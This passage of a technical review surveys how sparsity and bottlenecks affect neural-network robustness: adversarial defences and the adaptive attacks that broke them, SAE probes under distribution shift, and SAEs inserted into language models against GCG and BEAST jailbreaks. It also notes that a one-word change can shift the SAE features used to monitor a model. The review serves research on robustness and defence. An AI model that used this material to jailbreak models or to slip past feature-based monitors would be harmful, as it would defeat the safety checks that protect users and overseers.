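Stevinson and colleagues argue that these results rule out reduced capacity as the cause of the vulnerability, because reduced capacity should have lowered accuracy under attack as well as accuracy on corrupted images. But the same reasoning counts against overlap in the final layer as the main cause, because overlap should have made networks with two dimensions much easier to attack than networks with ten, as it does in the worked case.

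The experiment may have been unable to detect such a difference. The attack defeated nearly all the networks, so the narrow ones could not have done much worse. The images that a two-dimensional network still classifies correctly may also be unusually easy, which would make the network look more robust than it is. Alternatively, attackers may mostly exploit weaknesses in the earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not remove.

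ResNet-50 would allow a better test because its clean accuracy changed little as the bottleneck narrowed, falling from 97.2% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and staying at about 83% on CIFAR-100. The correlation still rose, from 0.33 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.15 to 0.38 on CIFAR-100, so lost accuracy does not explain that trend. Measuring the smallest input change that makes each of these networks misclassify would show whether those with narrower bottlenecks are more fragile.

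### Weight decay as a hidden bottleneck

A network can also use few dimensions without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. The representation had 384 dimensions, but the number needed to explain 95% of its variance fell from 29 to 6.

| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
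|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlation rose most steeply as the effective dimension dropped from ten to nine, just below the number of classes. This is consistent with the ratio of classes to dimensions mattering more than the number of dimensions, though the evidence comes from only one series of networks on one dataset. Reducing the dimension from 29 to 12 may have removed mostly directions that the final classification did not need.

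The researchers suggest that ordinary weight decay may make networks vulnerable. However, they do not report these networks' accuracy under attack, and in the bottleneck experiments the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.89 while accuracy under attack barely changed.

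## Sparse activations as a defence, and what stronger attacks showed

A network can use many dimensions overall and still keep only a few units active on any one input. This property, called population sparsity, might help against attacks because inactive units block small disturbances. Researchers built two well-known defences on it and reported large gains in robustness, but the gains disappeared when others designed attacks specifically for those defences. Some other sparse methods have a firmer basis because they come with a proof that small changes to the input have limited effects, but researchers have tested them only on small problems.

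### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, silenced weak units at random each time a network classified an image. In a layer with activations hⱼ, their method makes r random draws, each of which picks unit j with probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ |hᵢ|, summed over all units i.

The method sets a unit to zero if it never draws that unit. It divides each surviving activation by the unit's chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r, which keeps the unit's average activation unchanged. For example, if three units have activations of 6, 3 and 1 and the method makes three draws, the units survive 94%, 66% and 27% of the time. When the weakest unit survives, its activation rises from 1 to about 3.7.

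The method needs no retraining. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 was 31.0% accurate under a multi-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. Pruning raised this to 76.7% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.8% to 83.3%.

The paper's own results gave reason to doubt the defence. An attack computed on the original network, without the pruning, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 50.8%. That was much more effective than an attack using the defended network's own gradients. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to the random pruning, which made gradients noisy and computationally demanding to calculate. They also tried weight sparsity, keeping only a network's largest weights, and found that it gave no protection. The attacker could still use the sparse network's gradients, and disturbances passed through the remaining weights.

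*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested the defence with an attack that accounted for its randomness. Accuracy was 9% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 4 levels out of 255), and 0% when the limit was 0.031. The randomness had made individual gradients unreliable, and dividing by very small survival probabilities had made them numerically unstable. This was gradient masking. Seven of the nine defences that the paper examined from one 2018 conference relied on it.

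### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a defence without randomness. They replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

Layers differ in size, so the designer chooses a sparsity ratio γ instead of k. A layer with N units keeps γN of them active, rounded down. At γ = 0.1, about a tenth of the units are active on each image. TopK SAEs, including those inserted into language models, select their active features in the same way.

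Suppose a layer has five units and k = 2, and a tiny change to the image swaps the order of the third and fourth units:

| | Values before the activation function | After ReLU | After k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.69, −0.30 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.69, 0 | 0.90, 0, 0.70, 0, 0 |
| Changed image | 0.90, 0.20, 0.69, 0.70, −0.30 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.69, 0.70, 0 | 0.90, 0, 0, 0.70, 0 |

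If a unit in the next layer subtracts the fourth value from the third, the result changes from 0.01 to −0.01 with ReLU, but from 0.70 to −0.70 with k-winners-take-all.

Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps because the gradient is undefined wherever one occurs. They proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the input almost always changes the set of winners. They explained that such a network can still learn because different training images activate largely separate sets of units in a wide layer, so training can adjust the weights for one image without disturbing the others much. Training was slow when γ was below 0.2, so they started with a higher ratio and lowered it in small steps.

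Their main experiments on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-18 and several attacks, with a limit of 0.031 per pixel:

| Training | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under any attack they tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all, γ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
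| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |

Measured robustness rose as γ fell to about 0.1. Below that, both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack dropped sharply. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a smaller γ makes the jumps larger but less frequent, and that having fewer jumps leaves the attacker more places with a usable gradient.

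### Why the gains did not last

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. An attack suited to k-winners-take-all at γ = 0.1, with the same limit per pixel, reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% with ordinary training and from about 50% to 0.16% with adversarial training.

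Tramèr and colleagues plotted the network's scores near a clean image and found that they stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient at any point describes only the small plateau around that point, not what lies beyond the next jump. This is enough to mislead a standard attack, but an attack that did not depend on the exact local gradient could still find images that fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that the jumps might create new errors, even around images that an ordinary network would classify correctly and confidently.

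K-winners-take-all seems to have made adversarial training less effective. The same kind of network with ReLU had kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% for another adversarially trained network at the same limit, and their attacks could not lower it further. Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds harmful inputs for the network to learn from. Because k-winners-take-all interfered with that attack, training probably missed most of those inputs.

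These results remove the evidence that keeping few units active makes a network robust, but they don't prove that it can't. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they tested might still be useful. K-winners-take-all makes activations both sparse and discontinuous, so testing it cannot show what sparsity would do without the discontinuity.

### An attacker who cannot see the network

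k-winners-take-all might still have been useful against attackers without access to a network's weights. With ordinary training, Xiao and colleagues found that it kept 62.6% accuracy under attacks transferred from a different network, compared with 18.9% for ReLU. With adversarial training, the difference was only 73.4% to 71.0%.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested this more thoroughly for nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Their strongest attacker could submit images to the defended network, see its answers, and train a substitute network on them. In different tests, they gave this attacker between 1% and 100% of the original training data. In almost all cases, k-winners-take-all performed about the same as an undefended network or slightly worse. They attribute the slightly worse CIFAR-10 results to a small difference in clean accuracy between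 two software implementations, not necessarily to the defence itself.

Mahmood and colleagues argue that we should expect this. If a new activation function barely changes a network's behaviour on clean images, a substitute trained to imitate that behaviour should still be useful to an attacker. The large advantage that Xiao and colleagues found may have come from their choice of source network, which was not trained to imitate the defended one.

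### Sparse projections that limit the attacker

Sparsity could also help by limiting how much a change to the input can change the output. This protection would not depend on the attacker's gradients being unreliable.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, studied sparse principal component analysis. Each component is a weighted sum of only a few of an image's pixels, whereas ordinary principal component analysis uses nearly all of them. The sparsity is in the weights of a single linear layer, W, at the front of the network.

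If a linear classifier u then separates two classes, its score is u·Wx + b. Let m be the margin, the distance of the score from zero on the correct side. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can move the score by at most ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, where ‖Wᵀu‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights that the pixels end up with. The classification therefore cannot change as long as

ε < m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁.

If the attacker is instead limited in the overall length of the change, the same formula holds with the length of Wᵀu in place of the sum. Both results are exact for a linear classifier, so a stronger attack would not change them.

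Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, and Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights in each component, so each component uses 39 pixels. For example, if a component has length 1 and equal weights on all 784 pixels, its absolute weights add up to 28, and an attacker can shift its output by up to 28ε. If it has equal weights on only 39 pixels, they add up to about 6.2, and the attacker can shift its output by only about 6.2ε.

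This is an advantage only if the margin doesn't shrink as much. When the difference between the classes is spread evenly over all the pixels, the dense component also picks up 4.5 times as much of it, so the two are equally robust. When the difference lies entirely in the 39 pixels, the sparse component withstands changes about 20 times as large as the dense one does. So sparse weights help by removing connections that carry little useful information, as with the unused input values in the earlier low-rank case.

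The argument is weaker when the limit is on the perturbation's overall length. Steunou and colleagues say that sparsity reduces the attacker's influence in this case too, but this does not follow from their set-up, in which every component has length 1 whether or not it is sparse.

In their experiments, a small non-linear network classified the components, so only the general bound applies, which is looser than the proofs for linear classifiers. On MNIST, under a one-step FGSM attack of 0.1 per pixel, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. Accuracy without an attack was nearly identical. The sparse version also did better on a two-class task made from CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and frogs, in greyscale). Its advantage was generally larger when the attack was limited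 by the change to each pixel than when it was limited by the overall length of the perturbation.

The advantage was only slight under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Gradient masking may therefore have contributed to the larger gains, or Square Attack may have been too weak to reveal the full difference. The researchers do not report results for the full AutoAttack set, which includes Square Attack, or for repeated training runs.

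Their result also appears to conflict with that of Barsbey and colleagues, who found that networks with most of their weight in a few units were easier to attack. However, the two studies made different weights sparse. Dropping uninformative pixels may improve robustness, while concentrating weight inside the network may make the remaining directions more sensitive.

### A guarantee for sparse codes

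Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a result about representations in which few entries are active, which is closer to the sparsity of k-winners-take-all. Their encoder describes an input x with a dictionary D of directions of length 1, by finding the code z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

A linear classifier then predicts the class from the code. The objective resembles that of an SAE, but the encoder solves the minimisation for each input instead of using a single trained layer.

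In the five-unit example, sparse coding avoids the jump seen with k-winners-take-all, because an entry that becomes active starts from zero. If the dictionary directions are at right angles, sparse coding moves every value towards zero by λ and sets those smaller than λ to zero. With λ = 0.5, the original image gives (0.40, 0, 0.20, 0.19, 0) and the changed image gives (0.40, 0, 0.19, 0.20, 0). The next layer's reading moves from 0.01 to −0.01, just as with ReLU.

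The guarantee for general dictionaries rests on two assumptions. One is that small groups of dictionary directions are close to being at right angles. A constant η, which must be below 1, measures how far groups of s directions depart from this. The other is a positive "encoder gap". For each dictionary direction dᵢ, calculate

gᵢ = λ − |dᵢ·(x − Dz)|.

This is zero for active entries, and for inactive ones it measures how far they are from becoming active. The encoder gap τ is the (s + 1)th smallest of these numbers, so all but s entries are at least τ away from becoming active. In the five-unit example the numbers are 0, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.2, so τ = 0.2 for s = 3.

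If an attacker changes the input by a length of at most ν, and τ is greater than 2ν, then the code changes by a length of at most

ν / √(1 − η).

The predicted class is therefore certain to stay the same if

ν ≤ min(τ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/c),

where ρ is the margin between the top two class scores and c is the largest distance between the weights of any two classes. An attack can succeed only by activating new entries or by moving the existing ones far enough to overcome the margin.

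Overlap between dictionary directions weakens the guarantee. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then η is at most (s − 1)μ. One of Sulam and colleagues' synthetic dictionaries had 120 directions in 100 dimensions and a maximum overlap of 0.054. With s = 10, the code could change by at most 1.4 times as much as the input. Doubling the overlap would raise this limit to about six times. Actual changes may be much smaller, but the theorem guarantees little robustness for a sparse code with strongly overlapping features.

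The certified limit also cannot exceed λ/2, because no gᵢ is larger than λ. Raising λ allows a larger limit but removes information from the code. The MNIST tests used a dictionary of 256 directions and set λ to 0.2 and 0.3, so the limit could be at most 0.1 and 0.15 respectively, for images scaled to a length of at most 1. On 200 test images, the method correctly classified and certified a similar share to randomised smoothing, a standard method that classifies many noisy copies of an image. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong (0.01% in these tests) and it takes far more computation.

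### Judging a claim that sparsity makes a network robust

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, attacks without gradients beat those with them, unlimited attacks sometimes fail, random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss, and a larger limit does not help the attacker. They warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as proven free of masking. The signs can expose a bad test, but their absence does not establish robustness. Without a mathematical guarantee, a convincing claim should pass at least these checks:

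- Someone has attacked the finished defence with a method designed for it. Almost all of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined had tried this, and their attempts were still too weak, so tests by independent researchers are especially valuable. If the defence includes adversarial training, the attack used in training must suit it too.
- Attacks that transfer from other networks, or that only query the defended one, do less damage than attacks with full access. Stochastic activation pruning failed this check, as did the low-rank ResNet-50 of Sanyal and colleagues. k-winners-take-all passed it in its designers' tests and still fell to 0%. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.
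- Accuracy falls steadily as the limit on the attack grows, and reaches zero when there is no limit. If it levels off above zero, the attack is probably failing, unless the classifier ignores its input.
- The comparison is between networks with similar clean accuracy, or at least reports the loss. Stochastic activation pruning greatly improved the scores of some attacked game-playing agents, but it lowered the scores of unattacked agents in all six Atari games tested, by up to 66%.
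- The result holds over several training runs, and over repeated attacks from different starting points, which Tramèr and colleagues say can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. Leavitt and Morcos's adversarial result rests on many training runs, but only on standard attacks.

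## Evidence on distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change in the data, usually not caused by an attacker. Papers that compare sparse and distributed codes often group it with other problems under the name of robustness. Wrong labels and small training sets make a task harder to learn, but the test inputs are still of the same kind as the training inputs. A new domain changes the inputs, for example from photographs to sketches or from English to French. Harder tasks may or may not involve a shift, since a hard problem may be unlike the training data or may just take more work. Sparse features have shown their largest gains with wrong labels, where the inputs do not shift.

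### Wrong labels

The best-known evidence in favour of monosemantic features comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability* (a different group from the one that trained filters on object parts). They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, by contrastive learning, which uses no labels. They then obtained monosemantic features in two ways. First, they trained a TopK SAE on the network's features, with 256 SAE features active on each image. Second, they trained a new network whose features could not be negative, which makes the features sparse and makes each one respond almost only to a single class.

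The researchers froze each set of features and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on them. Some of the training labels were wrong, but the test labels were correct. The table shows test accuracy.

| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
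| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The SAE features scored 0.6 points lower with clean labels (the paper reports the difference as 0.4) but 11.5 points higher with 90% wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, the gains with 90% wrong labels were smaller, at 3.4 points for the SAE features and 9.2 for the non-negative ones.

A probe can learn from labels that are 90% wrong because the errors are spread over 99 other classes. A tenth of the boathouse photographs are still labelled "boathouse", while any particular wrong label appears on about 0.9% of them. The probe has to learn this pattern without also memorising the errors, so the experiment measures resistance to overfitting. Ordinary regularisation, which limits how closely a probe can fit its training data, might provide some of the same benefit.

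Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse probes with well-tuned dense ones and found no such gain. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model, for 113 yes-or-no tasks. The dense probes read all the activations, while the sparse probes read at most 128 SAE features, those whose average activations differed most between the two answers. With up to half the labels flipped, sparse probes brought no meaningful improvement on average. The two studies are hard to compare directly because flipping half the labels in a two-class task leaves nothing to learn, while a 100-class task with 90% wrong labels still has a clear signal.

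One of the 113 datasets, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, already contained wrong labels. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the language models far more often than the dense probe did. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

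### Small training sets

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks, using a ReLU to keep the features non-negative. With 10% of the ImageNet-100 training set, or roughly 130 images per class, this raised validation accuracy by up to 3.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. It also lowered accuracy on the training images, which is consistent with reduced overfitting. The advantage shrank as the training set grew. But Kantamneni and colleagues, who used as few as two training examples per task, found no average benefit from having sparse probes available.

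For language models, Zhang and colleagues modified LoRA, a method that leaves a layer's weights alone and adds a small trainable update ABx to its output. Their version puts ReLUs around each step:

σ(A σ(B σ(x)))

This set about 37% to 46% of the update's intermediate activations to zero. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST-2, a sentiment classification task, and on Dolly, a set of general instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training, so they also used another model, ShieldGemma, to score the fine-tuned model's answers for harmful content (lower is better).

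| | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA with ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: harm score | 4.83 | 7.90 | 3.53 |
| SST-2: accuracy | 88.65% | 92.78% | 94.84% |
| Dolly: harm score | 4.83 | 6.12 | 6.04 |
| Dolly: similarity to reference answers | 10.21 | 14.08 | 14.48 |

The gain on SST-2 is large, but the harm scores hardly differ on Dolly, which is closer to how people usually fine-tune chat models. A second judge found a somewhat clearer difference on Dolly (23.8 against 22.6, with 20.9 before fine-tuning). The researchers measured how many activations were zero, not whether the remaining ones were monosemantic. The outer ReLU also means that the update can only add to a layer's outputs, and this restriction might itself limit the damage.

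### Why monosemantic features might resist wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues propose that monosemantic features keep classes better separated when labels are noisy. In the case they analyse, one unit has to help decide which of two features, x₁ and x₂, is larger. A monosemantic unit stores x₁ and a polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂. They measure separation by

J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the unit's mean values in the two classes and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations. With clean labels, J is 10.2 for the polysemantic unit and 6.2 for the monosemantic one. Wrong labels mix the classes, which brings the means together and increases the spread. This lowers J faster for the polysemantic unit, and once at least 25% of labels are wrong, the monosemantic unit scores higher.

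The proof is correct but explains little, because J depends on scale. Halving all of a unit's values doubles J without changing how well a classifier can use the unit. In this task, the sign of x₁ − x₂ always gives the right answer. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the right answer is still the more common label on each side of zero. With enough data, a classifier could therefore always be right using the polysemantic unit, but only about 77% accurate using the monosemantic one.

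A larger toy experiment supports the idea better. With 40 features in 20 dimensions, superposition improved accuracy on clean data but reduced it when 90% of the labels were wrong or the inputs were noisy.

The results on photographs may have a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues score a feature's monosemanticity by the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them. This is closer to class selectivity than to having one understandable meaning. If a feature is active almost only on boathouses, a few correct labels are enough to link it to the right class. That helps when some labels are wrong, but it doesn't show whether the feature would still respond to a drawing of a boathouse.

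### New kinds of input

Zhang and colleagues tested robustness to distribution shift by training probes on clean photographs and testing them on sketches, images with altered textures and photographs with added noise. Both kinds of monosemantic features gave higher accuracy than ordinary features, and the advantage grew with the amount of noise. The noise result seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that less selective networks cope better with corrupted images, though the two studies trained their networks very differently.

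In language models, the evidence mostly favours dense probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on shifted inputs for eight of their tasks, and dense probes generally did better than sparse ones. The researchers translated the text for three tasks, and for three others they altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. For the remaining two, they used existing, harder versions of grammar and logic tests.

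One especially clear failure involved a single SAE feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English. Its AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99 (0.5 is guessing). When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The feature was most active on the English phrase and did not respond to the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the training data but too broad.

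Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, the one where dense probes worked best. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objects that this is unfair to sparse probes. A model may represent a concept with a few features in one layer and many in another, so using the wrong layer hurts a probe limited to a few features more than a dense one.

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described testing probes on a single safety-relevant task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B with harmful and harmless requests, some wrapped in jailbreaks. Other prompts contained harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as counting its words. The shifted test set used different sources, jailbreaks and innocent instructions. None of the jailbreaks targeted the probes.

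Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit the data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than dense probes on the shifted set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

The researchers also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which combines all of the SAE's active features. The table shows the ordinary dense probe's AUC and how much the AUC falls when the probe uses the reconstruction instead.

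| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with the SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on shifted prompts as on new prompts of the same kind. These probes could use every feature in the reconstruction, so the loss can't be due to reading too few features. The SAE had left out information that was nearly redundant on familiar prompts but useful on unfamiliar ones.

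### Misleading cues and missing cues

Smith and colleagues had expected sparse probes to do better under shift. With enough data, any probe can learn to ignore random noise in its training set, leaving true signals, which still predict the label after the shift, and spurious cues, which no longer do. A dense probe can pick up many faint spurious cues, while a probe limited to a few features has to leave out most of them, along with most of the true signals.

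In an invented example of how these effects compete, a classifier has to tell cows from camels by two features, the animal's shape and the background. In training, each feature averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A dense readout adds the two features, while a sparse one uses only one.

| Test images | Sparse, shape | Sparse, background | Dense, both |
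|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Background no longer informative | 84% | 50% | 76% |
| Shape no longer informative | 50% | 84% | 76% |
| Background reversed (cows on sand, camels on grass) | 84% | 16% | 50% |

A person knows that shape is the better cue, but nothing in the training data shows this. If either cue is equally likely to become uninformative, a sparse readout will average 67% accuracy after the shift and a dense one 76%. The sparse readout would have to rely on the surviving cue more than about three-quarters of the time to beat the dense one. A reversed cue lowers the dense readout's accuracy more than an uninformative cue does, so in that case the sparse readout needs to choose correctly only more than half the time.

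Both kinds of mistake occur with real SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82 but mostly responded to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop, so the feature was a spurious cue even though it was sparse and easy to understand. The "living room" probe failed in the opposite way, because it relied on an English phrase and missed whatever would have worked in French.

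To find out which problem was more important, the researchers took three tasks on which sparse probes had done badly under distribution shift. OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight features for each task by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers then dropped the least relevant. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so at least on these tasks, the main problem was that the relevant features stopped working.

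Before testing their probes, Smith and colleagues removed some spurious cues from the training data, which left sparse probes less to gain from avoiding such cues. They found one through an SAE feature for question marks, which showed that only the harmless training prompts included questions. Correcting such differences helped the dense probes too. SAEs were useful for inspecting the data, although Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by looking at the text that most strongly activated a dense probe.

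The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than whether SAEs find the right features. He sees no strong reason to expect such classifiers to generalise better, and expects that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which to keep or remove. In the cow and camel example, they would remove the background feature because it represents the background, however accurate it was in training. The o1 experiment was a small test of this kind, with modest results.

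Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons for their result. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, the SAE may have missed or distorted the right concepts, or the SAE may represent spurious cues just as cleanly as true signals. Their results do not show which explanation is right.

### What late layers discard

Image classifiers can lose useful cues even without a sparse autoencoder. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of several deep networks. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, probes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7 of 19. The remaining layers, which the researchers call the tunnel, mostly compressed the representation until it used about as many directions as there were classes.

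They then trained new probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the network had never seen. Accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and then fell along with the number of directions. Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels. A network seems to keep roughly the information needed to recognise its own classes and discard much of what would help with others.

The result concerns low effective dimension, which is different from having few active units. It also involves recognising new classes with a new probe, rather than the same classes in unfamiliar images. But it does show that information that is useless for the training task can matter later.

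The effect also depends heavily on the training data. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the best layer's accuracy on new datasets remained at the layer just before the classifier. Of 64 networks, 39 kept less than 80% on average, and only four kept at least 95%. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average from 64% to 78%. More classes and higher-resolution images also helped. Of the widely used networks tested that were trained on the full ImageNet, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. Results on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 may therefore exaggerate how much compression hurts larger systems.

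These studies compare layers and networks that differ in many ways. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) comes closer to a causal test by varying the amount of compression directly. Neural collapse is an extreme form of compression in which all images of a class end up at nearly the same point. More collapse made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect but made the features less useful for new data, while less collapse had the opposite effects. The researchers therefore controlled collapse separately in different layers, which worked well for both purposes.

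Which representation is better under distribution shift depends on what the system should do with unfamiliar inputs. Compression may help if the system should stop, but it removes information the system needs if it has to keep working.

### Harder tasks and sparser activations

The studies so far compare different representations on the same inputs, while Jin and colleagues measured how one language model's activations change with the input. On MATH-500, a set of problems in five levels of difficulty, the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B became more concentrated in a few units as the level rose. The absolute correlation with difficulty was above 0.89 for each of three measures of sparsity.

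That figure appears to describe the averages of the five levels, which leave out most of the variation between problems. On individual problems from a larger dataset, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% energy was 0.13 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.27 for one with 1.5 billion, so difficulty accounted for about 2% and 7% of the variation in sparsity. In layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was weakly negative.

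Activations in the last layer also became sparser when the researchers added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, lengthened the background text or included statements that contradicted what the model had learned. In one test, they asked a question about the colour of mangoes after true sentences about bananas, false ones or a single unrelated word. The largest 5% of activations made up 57% of the total squared activation after the true sentences, 60% after the false ones and 76% after the unrelated word. The question was equally simple each time, so sparsity seems to increase with how unusual an input is as well as with how hard it is.

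To study where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained models from scratch on an artificial network of facts. Some test questions repeated training facts, and others required combining facts using rules. The pattern appeared consistently only in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, and it was slight. In the last checkpoint they compared, accuracy fell from 81% on familiar facts to 38% on the hardest questions, while Top-5% energy rose only from 29.6% to 30.1%. The hardest questions often had several valid answers, so they were more ambiguous as well as less familiar.

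The researchers suggest that training gradually gives familiar inputs a broader representation, while unfamiliar ones remain concentrated in fewer units. Over 5,000 training steps, Top-5% energy on training examples rose from about 0.275 to 0.318, then fell to about 0.278. They also prove that a similar rise and fall can occur in a simplified model. In that model, weight decay shrinks activations early in training, making them sparser, and later the gradients from examples that remain hard outweigh the decay and enlarge the activations again. But they trained their own models without weight decay, so the proof does not explain the early rise they observed.

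This evidence does not show that sparse activations cause wrong answers. A model may produce sparse activations and wrong answers because it has learned too little about an input, in which case spreading the activations over more units would not supply the missing information. The training run is also evidence against a simple causal link, because activations became sparser in the early period when accuracy rose from near chance to above 60%. A causal test would have to change the sparsity of the last hidden state without changing the input or what the model has learned.

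Sparsity can still be a useful signal of difficulty. Jin and colleagues used it to choose worked examples whose difficulty matched each new problem. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.6% on MATH-500 with these examples and 75.2% with examples chosen by an existing method, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

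## Sparse autoencoders inside language models under jailbreak tests

The SAE probes in the previous section read a language model's activations without changing them. Researchers have also inserted SAEs into the model, so that later layers receive only the information kept by the sparse code, and used SAE features to steer models towards refusing harmful requests. Both uses made jailbreaks less successful in published tests. But changing a single word can alter which SAE features are active, which is a problem for monitoring a model through those features.

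### Replacing a layer's activations with a reconstruction

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted an SAE into a middle layer of each of six models without changing the models' weights. Other researchers had trained the SAEs for interpretability. The next layer receives the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is lost. Gradients can pass through the SAE, so an attacker with full access could target the combined system.

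The tests used about 218 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and two attacks that append a string of tokens to each request: the gradient-based GCG and the gradient-free BEAST. When each attack targeted the model under test, the SAE lowered GCG's median success rate across the six models from 55.0% to 19.05%, and BEAST's from 19.35% to 9.7%. One caption in the paper labels these medians as results of transferred attacks, but the results for individual models fit targeted ones better.

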